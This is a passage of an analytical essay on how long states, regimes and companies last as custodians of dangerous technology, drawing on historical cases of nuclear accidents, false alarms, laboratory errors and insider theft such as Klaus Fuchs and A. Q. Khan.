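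A company can also keep doing the same work after a takeover. Google bought the AI laboratory DeepMind in 2014, and DeepMind went on doing research under its own name. If a takeover counts as the death of a company, the union of East and West Germany in 1990 should count as the death of a state, although few people would call it a failure of West Germany.

The sample leaves out small businesses that never reached the stock market, many of which close within a few years. It also covers only sixty years, so it can't show how the oldest companies survive. If the hazard rate were constant, almost no company would last 200 years, but several have. The Japanese builder Kongo Gumi, reputedly founded in 578, went into liquidation only in 2006. Daepp and colleagues also found that companies that started out larger tended to last longer.

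### Does size protect a state?

Large size didn't help ancient empires last. Kemp and his colleagues put the average lifespan of states through much of history at 326 years, but the average for "mega-empires", which covered more than a million square kilometres, at only 155, according to NZCity's *Why do societies collapse and what does it mean for us?* (2025). This is surprising, since a state has to survive for a while to conquer that much land. The United States, Russia, China and India are all above that size today.

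*Retrodicting the rise, spread, and fall of large-scale states*, a computer simulation of states in the Old World, offers a possible explanation for why protection against invasion might add little to a large state's lifespan. As a simulated state grows, fewer of its neighbours are strong enough to invade it. But its population also grows, until too many people are competing for positions in the elite and the state breaks down from within. Internal crises ended 30 per cent of all the simulated states, but every one of the largest. The simulation assumes that elite competition destroys states, so it can't confirm that it destroyed real ones.

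Large empires also tend to end with little warning. Ciliberti roughly measured an empire's size by the number of modern countries it covered. Empires that lasted less than three centuries typically grew to their maximum size and stayed there until they collapsed. Longer-lived empires shrank somewhat first but were still large at the end. The Soviet Union, similarly, was still the world's largest country in the year it dissolved.

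Fearon and Laitin (2003), in *Ethnicity, Insurgency, and Civil War*, found that more populous countries had a higher risk of civil war starting between 1945 and 1999. They argued that rebels do well where they can hide from government forces, and that mountains and a large population make hiding easier. Poorer countries also had a higher risk, which Fearon and Laitin attributed to weak police and armies.

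This doesn't mean that a populous state is more likely to end. Rebels in one province of India can start a civil war that leaves the other provinces and the national government intact, whereas a rebellion of the same size might overwhelm a small country. A count of wars also doesn't show whether the fighting reaches the places where a state keeps its weapons or laboratories, which matters a great deal for a custodian.

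Military power isn't a dependable protection either. Fazal (2004), in *State Death in the International System*, found that the states most vulnerable to disappearing were buffer states, which lie between two rivals. Each rival fears that the other will seize the buffer, and neither can convincingly promise to leave it alone. Location therefore mattered a lot, while a state's power was only weakly linked to its survival. Valeriano and Benthuysen (2012), in *When States Die*, define the death of a state as the formal loss of control over its foreign policy, so a country can die even if its people, officials and buildings remain.

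Conquest almost stopped eliminating states after 1945. Fazal, in *State Death*, attributes much of this change to an international norm against conquest, which the United States enforced. When Iraq annexed Kuwait in 1990, an American-led coalition reversed the annexation within seven months. If Fazal is right, the survival of many smaller states depends on the policy of one large state, and that policy can change much faster than the state itself. The Soviet Union, Yugoslavia and Czechoslovakia all broke up without being conquered by a foreign state, and the Soviet Union did so despite having a large arsenal that could deter invaders.

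### Coups and ordinary changes of government

Even when a state lasts for centuries, its rulers may change quickly. *Here today, gone tomorrow?*, by Haywood and two colleagues, examines the reigns of Chinese emperors from 221 BC to 1911. The half-life of a reign was ten years, about the same as that of a listed North American company. A reign therefore had about a 6.7 per cent chance of ending each year, which is not far below the 8 per cent at which Olson's bandit king, in the taxed estate example, would do better to plunder his subjects. An emperor who expected his son to succeed him would have had more reason for restraint.

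An ordinary change of government follows the regime's rules. The American constitution has limited presidents to two terms since 1951, so no administration can last as long as the typical listed company. This turnover probably helps the regime to last, because people who lose an election can wait for the next one. But it can disrupt custody of a dangerous technology if the new government cancels a programme or replaces the people who understood it.

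*Global Instances of Coups from 1950 to 2010* (Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne, 2011) defines a coup as an illegal and open attempt by soldiers or other members of the state elite to remove the sitting leader. It counts a coup as successful if the plotters hold power for at least seven days. It lists 457 attempts over the 61 years, of which 227 succeeded. With roughly 140 independent states in an average year, that is about one successful coup a year for every forty states. A state with that risk every year would have about a 70 per cent chance of at least one successful coup in fifty years.

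Hardly any state has that average risk, because coups happen mostly in poor countries and tend to recur in the same places. John Londregan and Keith Poole studied 121 countries between 1950 and 1982 and found that coups were 21 times as likely in the poorest as in the richest. Between 2020 and 2023, soldiers took power in Mali, Guinea, Sudan, Burkina Faso, Niger, Gabon and Myanmar, in two of them more than once. None of these countries is rich. A large population seems to protect a state less than wealth does. Pakistan has more than 200 million people and has had three successful coups, one of them after it tested nuclear weapons.

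Researchers disagree about which regimes last. Scheffer told Resource that the form of government made very little difference to the survival of premodern states, while Kemp told the Australian broadcaster ABC that democracy and inclusive institutions seem to help states last. For modern regimes, *Political science meets physical science* lists both established democracies and dictatorships that came out of a revolution, such as communist regimes and Iran, among the most durable. These dictatorships last because the revolution united the new elite, which then eliminated its rivals. Those rivals may have included anyone who might have noticed and reported a custodian's mistakes.

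New regimes can be especially fragile. *Cliophysics*, a study of modern African countries, found that in many of them the risk of regime change was high at first, then fell, then rose again as the regime lost legitimacy. This differs from Scheffer's finding that young states were safer, but both can be true because a state may go through several regimes while it is still young. A weapons store could therefore be at risk in the first years after a regime change, even if nobody doubts that the country will survive.

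### Why the average can mislead

The nine holders discussed earlier each had a 0.5 per cent chance of failing in a given year, slightly more than the rates for ancient empires imply. One such state has a 78 per cent chance of lasting fifty years, while a company with a half-life of 10.5 years has about a 4 per cent chance. The state is therefore about twenty times as likely to last as the company, but the chance that all nine states last is less than three times the company's.

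The table uses invented risks to show how the result changes with the number of holders and with how the risk is spread among them.

| Holders and their yearly risk of ending | Average yearly risk | Chance that all last fifty years |
|---|---|---|
| One at 0.5% | 0.5% | 78% |
| Three at 0.5% | 0.5% | 47% |
| Nine at 0.5% | 0.5% | 10.5% |
| Eight at 0.1% and one at 3% | 0.42% | 15% |
| Eight at zero and one at 3% | 0.33% | 22% |
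| Nine at 0.1% | 0.1% | 64% |

In the fourth row, eight of the nine holders each have a 95 per cent chance of lasting, but the ninth is so much less stable that the chance of all nine lasting is only 15 per cent. Making the other eight certain to last would raise this to 22 per cent, while bringing the ninth up to 95 per cent would raise it to 64 per cent. If a single failure could cause a catastrophe, a country may therefore do more good by spending money on guards and locks in the least stable holder's country than at home, even if that country is a rival.

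The calculation assumes that one state's collapse has no effect on the others, but a world war or a global depression could threaten several at once. If such shocks hit all nine together, the chance that all of them survive is higher than 10.5 per cent, because the failures cluster in fewer periods. The chance would be at most 78 per cent, if all nine either survived or collapsed together. But several states would then collapse at the same time, and each would get less help from the others.

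### When a custodian ends

A custodian can cease to exist without disaster. When the Soviet Union dissolved, Russia took over its smallpox collection and chemical weapons, and within five years it had also retrieved all the nuclear warheads from the other successor states. Libya survived as a state when Muammar Gaddafi's regime fell in 2011, but looters emptied army depots and thousands of shoulder-fired anti-aircraft missiles went missing.

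Kemp notes that when a modern state collapses, outsiders usually help to set up a new one quickly, and he cites Somalia and Afghanistan. Somalia is an odd example, because it had no effective national government for most of the 1990s and 2000s. Quick replacement is also reassuring only if the new government is fit to hold what it takes over. In Afghanistan, the Taliban took over the ministries within days of the old government's fall in 2021, along with much of its American equipment.

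How safely an institution hands over its dangerous material can matter more than how long the institution lasts. If nine states each have a 0.5 per cent yearly risk of collapse, as before, and one collapse in ten leads to a loss of material, the chance of fifty years without a loss is about 80 per cent. It would be 10.5 per cent if every collapse led to a loss. A chain of companies, each with a half-life of 10.5 years, could pass the material from one to the next. If one handover in twenty goes wrong, the chain has about an 85 per cent chance of fifty years without a loss, compared with 78 per cent for a single state that would lose everything if it collapsed. These failure rates are also invented, and nobody has measured the real ones.

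Some corporate handovers have gone badly. A gas leak at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984. In 1994, Union Carbide sold its share of the Indian company that ran the plant. The American chemical company Dow bought Union Carbide in 2001 but denied any responsibility for the site. Hundreds of tonnes of toxic waste stayed there until January 2025. But the Indian state of Madhya Pradesh had controlled the site since 1998, and it didn't get the waste removed quickly either.

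When a company goes bankrupt, its assets may be sold to pay its creditors. The genetic testing company 23andMe went bankrupt in 2025, and the assets for sale included the genetic data of its roughly 15 million customers. A non-profit led by the company's co-founder bought the business for $305 million. The weights of an advanced AI model would be an obvious asset to sell if its developer went bankrupt. A government could try to block an unsuitable buyer, but it would have to act before the sale went through, and it couldn't recall any copies that employees or creditors had already made.

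## Accidents and false alarms in stable states

In January 1961 the United States had one of the most stable regimes in the world, and a new president took office on schedule after a very close election. Four days later, a B-52 bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and two hydrogen bombs fell out. One of them completed most of the steps needed to detonate.

Nobody had tried to steal or misuse the bombs. Accidents like this one happen when machinery, routines or supervision fail, which is possible even in a politically stable country. Researchers disagree about whether a well-run organisation can prevent such accidents.

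### Two theories of accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow set out normal accident theory in 1984, five years after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. He classified systems by whether their parts can affect each other in ways nobody planned (complex interaction) and whether one failure sets off the next before anyone can step in (tight coupling). A university is complex but loosely coupled, so staff can usually fix an admissions error before it causes other problems. A nuclear reactor is both complex and tightly coupled. Perrow expected such systems to have serious accidents sooner or later, even with good managers and careful staff.

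High reliability theory is more hopeful. Researchers at Berkeley, including Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts, developed it by studying aircraft carriers and air traffic control, where people do dangerous work every day with few disasters. They attributed this record to backup systems, constant training, leaders who put safety first, and a habit of learning from small mistakes.

The two theories differ most sharply over backups. If an alarm misses one fire in 100, two independent alarms should both miss only one in 10,000. But if they share a power supply that is down one time in 1,000, they will both miss about one fire in 900, roughly eleven times as many. Engineers call failures with a shared cause common-mode failures. Perrow's followers add that backups make a system harder to understand and may tempt people to take more risks.

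In *The limits of safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan tested both theories against the records of American nuclear forces. These forces should have been an easy case for high reliability theory, because they had plenty of money, military discipline and a very strong reason to be careful. The theory predicted few close calls, backups that worked and faults that were fixed promptly. Normal accident theory predicted many close calls, some of them caused by the backups, and official reports that protected the organisation.

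Sagan found much more of what normal accident theory predicted. The Air Force had a radar station at Thule in Greenland to detect Soviet missiles. It kept a B-52 flying nearby as a backup, so that if the station went silent, commanders could tell whether the cause was an attack or a broken cable. The plane carried four hydrogen bombs. In January 1968 it caught fire, the crew bailed out, and it crashed on the sea ice about a dozen kilometres from the base. The bombs' conventional explosives went off and scattered plutonium, but there was no nuclear explosion. If the plane had hit the base and a bomb had exploded, commanders would have lost the radar and its backup at the same moment, just as they would in a Soviet attack.

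*Nuclear Weapons Security Crises* (Sokolski and Tertrais, 2013) lists similar mishaps from the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. A guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, mistook a bear for an intruder and raised the alarm. At a nearby airfield, a faulty system turned the alarm into the signal for a nuclear attack, and nuclear-armed fighters prepared to take off. Within days, radar operators picked up an unidentified object in space while a test tape was running, and their command post concluded that Cuba had fired a missile at Florida.

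In a conference summary, *Limits of safety*, Sagan adds a political obstacle to these technical ones. People in such organisations have their own interests to protect, which limits what they learn from accidents.

His evidence has weaknesses. He went looking for close calls, and any large organisation with good records will have some. Normal accident theory also doesn't predict when a disaster will happen, so no clean record can refute it. No American nuclear weapon has produced a nuclear explosion by accident. Still, other safety researchers share his doubts about the optimists. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) argues that high reliability research has limited use for complex, high-risk systems.

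If the optimists are right, a rich and disciplined custodian can make its weapons safe by spending more on training and backups. If Perrow is right, it also has to make the system simpler and slower, for instance by keeping fewer weapons on alert. Governments that fear a surprise attack are reluctant to do this.

### Always, never and the coded lock

Coded locks illustrate the always/never dilemma. If a bomb won't arm without a code from the president, a rogue officer can't use it, but neither can a loyal officer who has lost contact with Washington.

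In 1960 members of a congressional committee inspected American nuclear weapons in Europe. Sokolski and Tertrais recount that the only protection against theft or unauthorised use was an 18-year-old sentry with a carbine. Engineers then hurried to develop the permissive action link, a lock inside the weapon that blocks the arming circuit until someone enters the right code. In 1962 President Kennedy ordered these locks for the weapons in Europe.

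The armed forces were reluctant. The Joint Chiefs of Staff had argued that no single device could increase both safety and readiness, and that readiness came first. According to *When your security is too secure*, a post on a cryptography mailing list, some of the resistance was personal, because senior generals thought Kennedy too young and too liberal and took the order as a sign that he distrusted them. According to the post, he was actually worried about host countries and about Soviet-bloc troops overrunning the bases.

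The United States took longer to put locks on its missiles. *Permissive link for Minuteman*, a Pentagon memo of August 1963, postponed a decision on locks for the Minuteman, the main land-based missile, until a feasibility study was ready. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary at the time, believed for the rest of his career that he had had the locks installed. Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman launch officer, asked him about it in 2004 and described the conversation in a column preserved in a blog post, *CDI.ORG is now owned by a domain squatter* (2013). According to Blair, the Air Force fitted the locks but kept every code set to zeros until 1977 so that nothing could delay a launch. The Air Force later denied ever using eight zeros to enable a missile, though this may mean only that it never launched one.

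If Blair is right, the officers in charge of the missiles defeated a safeguard that McNamara, their civilian superior, thought essential. McNamara learned about the zeros only 36 years after leaving office, when Blair told him, and he was outraged. The presidency had passed between parties while the codes were set to zero, without any threat to the regime.

About half of the American nuclear weapons in Europe still had four-digit combination locks in the early 1980s, according to Sokolski and Tertrais, and the Air Force and Army replaced the last mechanical locks only in 1987. American submarine commanders could physically launch their missiles without any outside input until the early 1990s, and British commanders still could in 2013. British crews used a bicycle lock key to arm one type of nuclear bomb, which Britain kept until 1998.

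The navies had a reasonable argument. A submarine may lose contact with its government because an enemy has destroyed the government, and thieves can't easily board a submarine at sea. But that argument doesn't apply to bombs stored in sheds in West Germany.

### Safeguards and luck at Goldsboro

Officials often argue that close calls show that safeguards work. After two false alarms in 1980, Senators Hart and Goldwater concluded in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980) that "in a real sense the total system worked properly", because people had spotted the computer's mistake in time.

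In Sokolski and Tertrais's collection, Reid Pauly and Sagan suggest judging a near miss by how many safeguards were left, whether the one that worked was there by design or by luck, and what the organisation changed afterwards. A power plant that loses four of its five safety devices has come closer to an accident than one that loses two. If designers foresaw the problem, the incident counts in favour of safety. If nobody learned from it, a similar incident is as likely as before.

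The evidence from the 1961 Goldsboro accident is mixed. Until the late 1950s, crews kept a bomb's nuclear core separate from its explosives before arming it. Newer bombs had the core sealed inside. In *New Details on the 1961 Goldsboro Nuclear Accident* (2014), the National Security Archive published declassified records in which the Joint Chiefs called the risk of an accidental detonation in these newer bombs "negligible". In 1958, an officer briefing President Eisenhower told him that the risk approached zero.

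Both Goldsboro bombs were set to "safe". As the plane broke up, it tore out pins that normally stay in place until the crew releases the bomb, and each bomb began its arming sequence. The first bomb's parachute opened, and the bomb landed intact. Its arming switch stayed on "safe", which prevented an explosion. The second bomb fell freely, so its timer never started the high-voltage battery. The impact turned its switch to "armed" but also broke the contacts inside.

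In 1969, Parker Jones reviewed the accident. He supervised nuclear weapons safety at Sandia, the government laboratory that designs the weapons' non-nuclear parts. Three of the first bomb's four safety devices had failed, according to Arms Control Wonk (2013). Jones wrote in a memo that only a "low voltage switch" had prevented a catastrophe, as quoted in Vermont Public's *Document Sheds New Light On The Time The U.S. Almost Nuked Itself* (2013). An explosion would have been 260 times as powerful as the one at Hiroshima, according to the Los Angeles Times' *H-bomb nearly detonated on East Coast in 1961, author writes* (2013).

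The reply has some merit, because the switch was there by design. But it was the only safeguard left, switches of the same kind had failed in other accidents, and the second bomb showed that a crash could move one.

The government learned slowly. Engineers sped up work already under way to remove the cords that had pulled out some of the pins, but the Air Force kept flying armed bombers for seven more years, until the crash near Thule. Around then, officials set a standard that the chance of an accidental detonation should be no more than one in a million per year for an arsenal of ten thousand weapons or more. In the mid-1970s Sandia's engineers found that they couldn't show whether existing weapons would meet the standard in a fire or a crash. According to the National Security Archive, senior officials decided that because no accidental detonation had occurred, they could do more studies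 and improve the stockpile gradually. In 1979 the Defense Department accepted in principle that some weapons needed changes, but according to a history that Sandia completed in 1986, the four most worrying types were still a concern.

### Five false signals of war

On 27 October 1962, American destroyers blockading Cuba found the Soviet submarine B-59 and dropped small practice charges to signal it to surface. Washington had explained the signal to Moscow, but the crew apparently never heard. The submarine's batteries were nearly flat and it was extremely hot on board. The Americans didn't know that it carried a torpedo with a nuclear warhead. According to Vadim Orlov, an intelligence officer on board, the captain thought war might have begun and ordered his men to get the torpedo ready. Vasili Arkhipov, an officer of the same rank as the captain, helped calm him down, and the submarine surfaced.

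Some other veterans dispute parts of Orlov's story, so it is unclear how close the crew came to firing. But there is little sign that any safeguard worked as designed. Arkhipov was chief of staff for a group of four submarines and could have sailed in any of them. The following year the United States and the Soviet Union set up a direct line between their governments, but it would have been no use to a submerged crew.

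The American alarm of 9 November 1979 is better documented. Computers at NORAD, the American and Canadian air defence command, showed what looked like a full-scale Soviet missile attack on American command centres, bombers and missiles (Wright 2015, *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*). Ten fighters took off, as did the plane from which the president would direct a nuclear war, though he was not on board. Six minutes into the alarm, satellite data had not confirmed any missiles and commanders stood down, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists.

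*False Warnings of Soviet Missile Attacks during 1979-80 Led to Alert Actions* (National Security Archive, 2012) attributes the November 1979 false alarm to a software test. Staff were testing software that simulated an attack, and it got into NORAD's live display. NORAD could never reproduce the error. The Archive calls the usual explanation, that a technician loaded a training tape into the wrong computer, a distortion. NORAD had asked for a separate computer for such tests but was refused the money. GAO, the congressional auditor, had warned the Air Force about serious problems with the new system and recommended a redesign, but the Air Force accepted the deficient system in September 1979, two months before the alarm.

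NORAD then took steps to keep simulations off the live system, but in June 1980 a different fault caused another alarm. NORAD constantly tested its lines to other command posts by sending messages in the format of an attack warning, with zeros for the number of missiles. A 46-cent chip failed and replaced some of the zeros with twos, and bomber crews started their engines. Three days later, engineers looking for the fault reproduced it, and the crews started their engines again.

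These alarms give some support to both theories. The line check was a safety feature that helped cause the false warning, much as Perrow would have expected. But the warning system was well designed. It relied on satellites and radars that detect missiles in different ways, and neither showed an attack. The screening worked well too. Hart and Goldwater report that between January 1979 and June 1980, officers held 147 conferences on detections that might have threatened North America. Four alarms went to a higher-level conference, and none led to the final one, which would have included the president. After the false warning, NORAD changed the test message and began to monitor what it was sending.

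The screening left very little time, however. The National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* recounts how William Odom, a colonel on the White House staff, received a call reporting that a submarine off Oregon had launched a missile. He later told his boss, Zbigniew Brzezinski, that it had made him "wonder how to use the remaining four or five minutes". Sagan warns that the same faults during a crisis, or at the same time as a Soviet missile test, could have led commanders to take much more dangerous steps than starting engines. *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System* summarises 1985 testimony in which GAO reported that false warnings were still occurring.

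On 26 September 1983, Soviet satellites falsely reported the launch of one American missile and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, told his superiors that the alarm was false. He thought the Americans were unlikely to start a war with only five missiles, and he distrusted the new satellite system. Investigators later attributed the error to sunlight reflected from high clouds.

Petrov's job was to question the computer's warnings, so this too was partly good design. But he later said that his colleagues, who had more conventional military training, would probably have reported an attack. The alarm also came at a tense time, three weeks after Soviet fighters had shot down a Korean airliner. Documents published by the National Security Archive (2018) show that some Soviet leaders feared a surprise attack by the West that year. Even if Petrov had reported an attack, his superiors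 might well have waited for radar confirmation. Engineers changed the software afterwards, but the authorities reprimanded Petrov for failing to keep his log and hid the incident from the public until after the Cold War.

In January 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a large rocket to study the northern lights. Norway had notified Russia weeks before, but the notice never reached the radar crews, who saw something that resembled a missile from an American submarine. President Boris Yeltsin activated the briefcase he would have used to authorise a nuclear strike. Within minutes the radars showed the rocket heading away from Russia.

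Some Russian specialists think Western accounts exaggerate the danger, since relations were good and nobody expected an attack. But good relations are not a safeguard built into the system. In 2000 the American and Russian governments agreed to open a joint centre in Moscow for sharing data on missile launches, but it never opened.

### Missiles in the wrong place

Experience hasn't eliminated simple mistakes. In August 2007, crews at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota loaded twelve cruise missiles onto a B-52 that was to take them to Louisiana for disposal. Six of them carried real nuclear warheads instead of dummies. Several people were supposed to check, but none did it properly. The warheads went without the special guards they required for about 36 hours. Nobody in North Dakota had reported them missing by the time staff in Louisiana noticed them.

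The warheads could not have exploded by themselves, so the last safeguard against a nuclear explosion was still in place. The safeguards against theft had failed completely, and the warheads were not stolen only because no thief learned of the mistake before an observant ground crew did. The Air Force responded strongly. Its top civilian and top general lost their jobs in 2008, and it created a new command for its nuclear forces. Yet in 2014 it found that about 90 missile launch officers in Montana had cheated on proficiency tests or known about the cheating.

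On 9 March 2022, India accidentally fired a cruise missile into Pakistan, another country with nuclear weapons. It flew more than 100 kilometres past the border and damaged property near the town of Mian Channu, but killed nobody. The missile had no warhead, and Pakistan's air force tracked it and didn't retaliate. India didn't acknowledge the launch until two days later, although the two armies had a hotline. It initially blamed a technical malfunction, but an inquiry found that officers had departed from standard procedure, and the government dismissed three of them. Sagan would expect the government to blame individual officers, which doesn't explain why one crew's errors could launch the missile or why India didn't use the hotline.

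### Live anthrax by courier

Government laboratories have made the same sort of mistake with pathogens. In June 2014 scientists at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in Atlanta treated anthrax bacteria with a chemical to kill them and sent samples to colleagues in laboratories with fewer precautions. Some of the bacteria may have survived. The scientists had used an untested method and hadn't waited long enough to see whether anything would grow. Around 80 staff may have been exposed, and many took antibiotics. The forgotten smallpox vials in Maryland, which decades of stocktaking had missed, were discovered a few weeks later.

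The CDC published a frank account of its error, suspended shipments from its high-containment laboratories and tightened its rules. But another part of the same government was making almost the same mistake. In May 2015 a private company in Maryland found live anthrax in a sample that was supposed to be dead. The sample came from Dugway Proving Ground, an Army site in Utah that had been killing anthrax with radiation and sending it out for more than ten years. The radiation didn't reliably kill the spores, and Dugway's tests used samples too small to detect the survivors. About half of the batches still in storage at Dugway contained live spores. Investigators traced shipments to more than 190 laboratories, some of them abroad.

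Nobody fell ill in either case, whereas anthrax from a Soviet military plant at Sverdlovsk killed dozens of people in 1979. Antibiotics may have helped in Atlanta, and the spores from Dugway were mostly in liquid, which people are less likely to inhale than powder. But the Army's safeguard, a test for surviving spores, had failed for a decade, and an outside company discovered the problem by chance. Even when one agency learns well from its mistakes, the state can fail to warn other agencies.

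### What 81 years without a nuclear war can show

Eighty-one years without a nuclear war may sound like enough to prove that the risk is tiny, but they prove surprisingly little.

Suppose the chance of a nuclear war is *p* every year, and one year doesn't affect the next. The chance of 81 years without one is then (1 − *p*)^81. If *p* were 3.7 per cent, that chance would be about 5 per cent. Statisticians therefore call 3.7 per cent the 95 per cent upper bound on *p*, since a higher risk would make the actual record very unlikely. The rule of three is a quick way to estimate this bound, which is about 3/*n* when something hasn't happened in *n* tries.

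The true risk could be well below the upper bound. A risk of 0.1 per cent a year would have given a 92 per cent chance of 81 years without nuclear war, and a risk of 1 per cent would still have given 44 per cent. The record is too short to distinguish these risks with any confidence, though over the next fifty years the smaller implies about a 5 per cent chance of nuclear war and the larger about 40 per cent. It would take 3,000 years without nuclear war to bring the upper bound down to 0.1 per cent. To confirm the American standard for accidental detonations from experience alone, the country would have to go three million years without one.

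The calculation also treats every year alike, though only one country had the bomb in the first four. Gavin argues that the threat of all-out nuclear war has decreased enormously since then. If so, the earlier years are weak evidence about the present. But using only the 35 years since the Soviet Union dissolved leaves less evidence, and gives an upper bound of 8.6 per cent.

Another approach is to break the route to disaster into steps, some of which have happened, and estimate how likely each one is. Hellman notes in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment* that engineers already do this for nuclear power and spaceflight, though he sees significant difficulties in applying it to nuclear war. In *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013) built such a model for a war in which the United States or Russia launches because it mistakenly believes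 the other has attacked. Their model doesn't cover deliberate attacks or unauthorised launches.

In the model, war begins when officers take a false alarm seriously enough to tell their country's leader, and the leader decides to launch. The rate of false alarms comes from American figures for 1977 to 1983, which the model also applies to Russia. The yearly chance of a crisis as tense as the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 is between zero and 6 per cent in the model, most likely 2 per cent, and such a crisis lasts 13 to 30 days. During a crisis, officers alert the leader on weaker evidence of an attack.

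Barrett and colleagues ran the model 10,000 times with different values for these uncertain quantities. The median result was a 0.9 per cent chance of war per year, and the mean was 2 per cent. The middle 90 per cent of results ran from 0.02 to 7 per cent per year, which over fifty years gives a chance of war between 1 and 97 per cent. About half of the estimated risk came from calm periods, because they last so much longer than crises. The median falls to 0.3 per cent per year if leaders would never believe an alarm during calm periods.

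The range is so wide partly because nobody knows what a leader would do during a false alarm. Barrett and colleagues knew of only one, the Norwegian rocket, that had led a president to consider an immediate nuclear response, and it did not end in a launch. They began by treating every probability of a launch from zero to one as equally likely, then adjusted for that one case. This method gives an average chance of one in three that the next leader in that position would launch. People who think any sane president would wait for the first explosion will find this far too high.

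Barrett and colleagues acknowledge these problems and advise readers to trust the ranges and trends more than any single number. The figures for false alarms were already thirty years old in 2013, and the estimates of crises came mostly from the Cold War, so they may be too high. But the model leaves out many ways a war could start by mistake, and including them would raise the estimated risk.

The model is more useful for comparing policies. If both countries kept their missile submarines far from each other's coasts, and each could convince the other that it had, leaders would have more time to check an alarm. In the model, this cuts the median risk from 0.9 to 0.3 per cent a year. Taking both countries' forces off alert half the time, in secret so that neither could exploit it, roughly halves the risk.

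American officials have set a numerical limit on the probability that a nuclear bomb will explode by accident, but the research institute RAND found that the United States appears to have no consistently used method of assessing the risk of accidental nuclear war.

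## Theft, leaks and sales by insiders

A custodian can go decades without an accident and still lose its technology, because the people it lets work on it can give the secret away. To take invented odds, if each person with access has a one in 10,000 chance of doing so in any given year, and 1,000 people have access, the chance that none of them does so in ten years is about 37 per cent. With 50 people, it is about 95 per cent. Large states tend to give many people access to secrets; about four million Americans hold security clearances.

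A long-lived state also has more time to lose a secret. The chance that the 50 people keep their secret falls from 95 to 78 per cent over fifty years. Someone who copies a drawing leaves the original in place, so an inventory would not reveal the copying.

### Klaus Fuchs and the plutonium bomb

Klaus Fuchs, a German physicist and communist, fled to Britain in 1933. In 1941 he joined Britain's secret work on the atomic bomb and soon began passing information to Soviet intelligence. The British sent him to the United States in late 1943 to help the Manhattan Project, the programme that built the first nuclear weapons. From August 1944 he worked at Los Alamos, the laboratory in New Mexico that designed them. In 1945 he gave a Soviet courier a detailed description of the plutonium bomb.

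British security officers had seen reports that Fuchs was a communist but cleared him anyway, and the Americans relied on the British checks. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, wanted scientists to know only what their own jobs required. But Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's director, held regular talks where senior scientists could discuss the whole design, because he thought they would solve problems faster. He was probably right, but the talks also gave Fuchs access to information beyond what his own job required.

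Fuchs had been spying for about eight years when American codebreakers found clues in old Soviet telegrams that identified him. By then he headed theoretical physics at Britain's atomic research centre. He confessed in January 1950 and served nine years of a fourteen-year sentence. The Soviet Union had already tested its first bomb, a close copy of the American one, in August 1949.

Historians commonly estimate that espionage saved the Soviet Union a year or two on building a bomb. It is hard to say how much difference Fuchs made on his own, because Soviet scientists could have built one eventually without help, and Theodore Hall, a young American physicist at Los Alamos, passed on similar information.

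### A. Q. Khan, thief and salesman

The Pakistani metallurgist Abdul Qadeer Khan stole nuclear technology and later sold it. In the early 1970s he worked for a Dutch engineering company that served Urenco, a European consortium that enriches uranium for power stations. The job gave him access to designs for centrifuges, the spinning machines that enrich the uranium. He went home in December 1975 with copied designs and the names of suppliers, and soon ran Pakistan's enrichment programme. Ruud Lubbers, a Dutch minister at the time and later prime minister, said in 2005 that the authorities had let Khan go because the CIA wanted to keep watching him.

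From the late 1980s, Khan and a network of engineers and businessmen in several countries sold centrifuge technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya. Libya also received a design for a nuclear warhead, which it later handed over in bags from a tailor's shop in Islamabad. China had apparently given the design to Pakistan years before Libya received it.

The network had been selling for about sixteen years by October 2003, when Western governments diverted a Libya-bound ship carrying centrifuge parts. Intelligence agencies had known about some of its business for several years but had delayed acting to learn more. Libya gave up its weapons programme that December. In February 2004 Khan confessed on television, and President Pervez Musharraf pardoned him the next day.

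Swiss investigators later found electronic designs for smaller, more advanced warheads on computers belonging to Khan's associates. The Swiss government had the files destroyed in 2007, but announced in 2009 that it had found more copies in its own archives, and the number of other copies is unknown.

Khan clearly stole from his Dutch employer, but it is less clear that he stole from Pakistan. He said in his confession that he had acted without permission. Pakistan's government maintained this account and never let foreign investigators question him. Khan later retracted the confession and said the army had supervised a shipment of centrifuges to North Korea in 2000. The government denied this, but both it and Khan had obvious reasons to lie.

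The evidence that the Pakistani state approved Khan's sales differs by customer. The North Korean deal looks most like state policy, because Pakistan was buying missiles from North Korea in the 1990s and may have paid partly in centrifuge technology. The Libyan deal looks most like private business, since Libya paid the network large sums and Pakistan had little to gain. Iran is harder to judge because some senior officers favoured nuclear cooperation with it, but no public document proves that they approved the sales.

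This uncertainty matters because theft and transfers that the state tolerates need different remedies. Better guards and audits might have stopped a man who was stealing from the state, but guards would have let through a shipment that generals had approved. A third possibility is that officials gave a national hero so much freedom that nobody checked what he did with it. The sales went on under two military rulers and the elected governments between them, so changes of leadership did little to stop them.

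### The anthrax letters

In the weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001, someone posted letters containing anthrax spores to American news organisations and two senators. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. The FBI spent years investigating a scientist named Steven Hatfill, and the government later paid him a 5.8 million dollar settlement. In 2008 the FBI concluded that the culprit was Bruce Ivins, who worked on anthrax vaccines at the Army's laboratory at Fort Detrick, Maryland. Ivins killed himself before prosecutors could charge him, so the case never went to trial.

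Part of the case rested on a few unusual mutations in the anthrax from the letters. Investigators looked for these mutations in more than 1,000 samples from laboratories that held the same strain. Only eight samples had all of them, and the FBI traced all eight to a flask in Ivins's care. Other people had access to that flask, so investigators used evidence such as his late nights in the laboratory to single him out.

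A committee of the National Academies, which advise the American government on science, reviewed the work in 2011. It found that the genetic evidence was consistent with the flask being the source but did not prove it. The same mutations might have arisen separately in another culture, for example, and the FBI had not explored this possibility thoroughly. The committee concluded that science alone could not establish where the anthrax came from. The FBI replied that it had always relied on other evidence as well.

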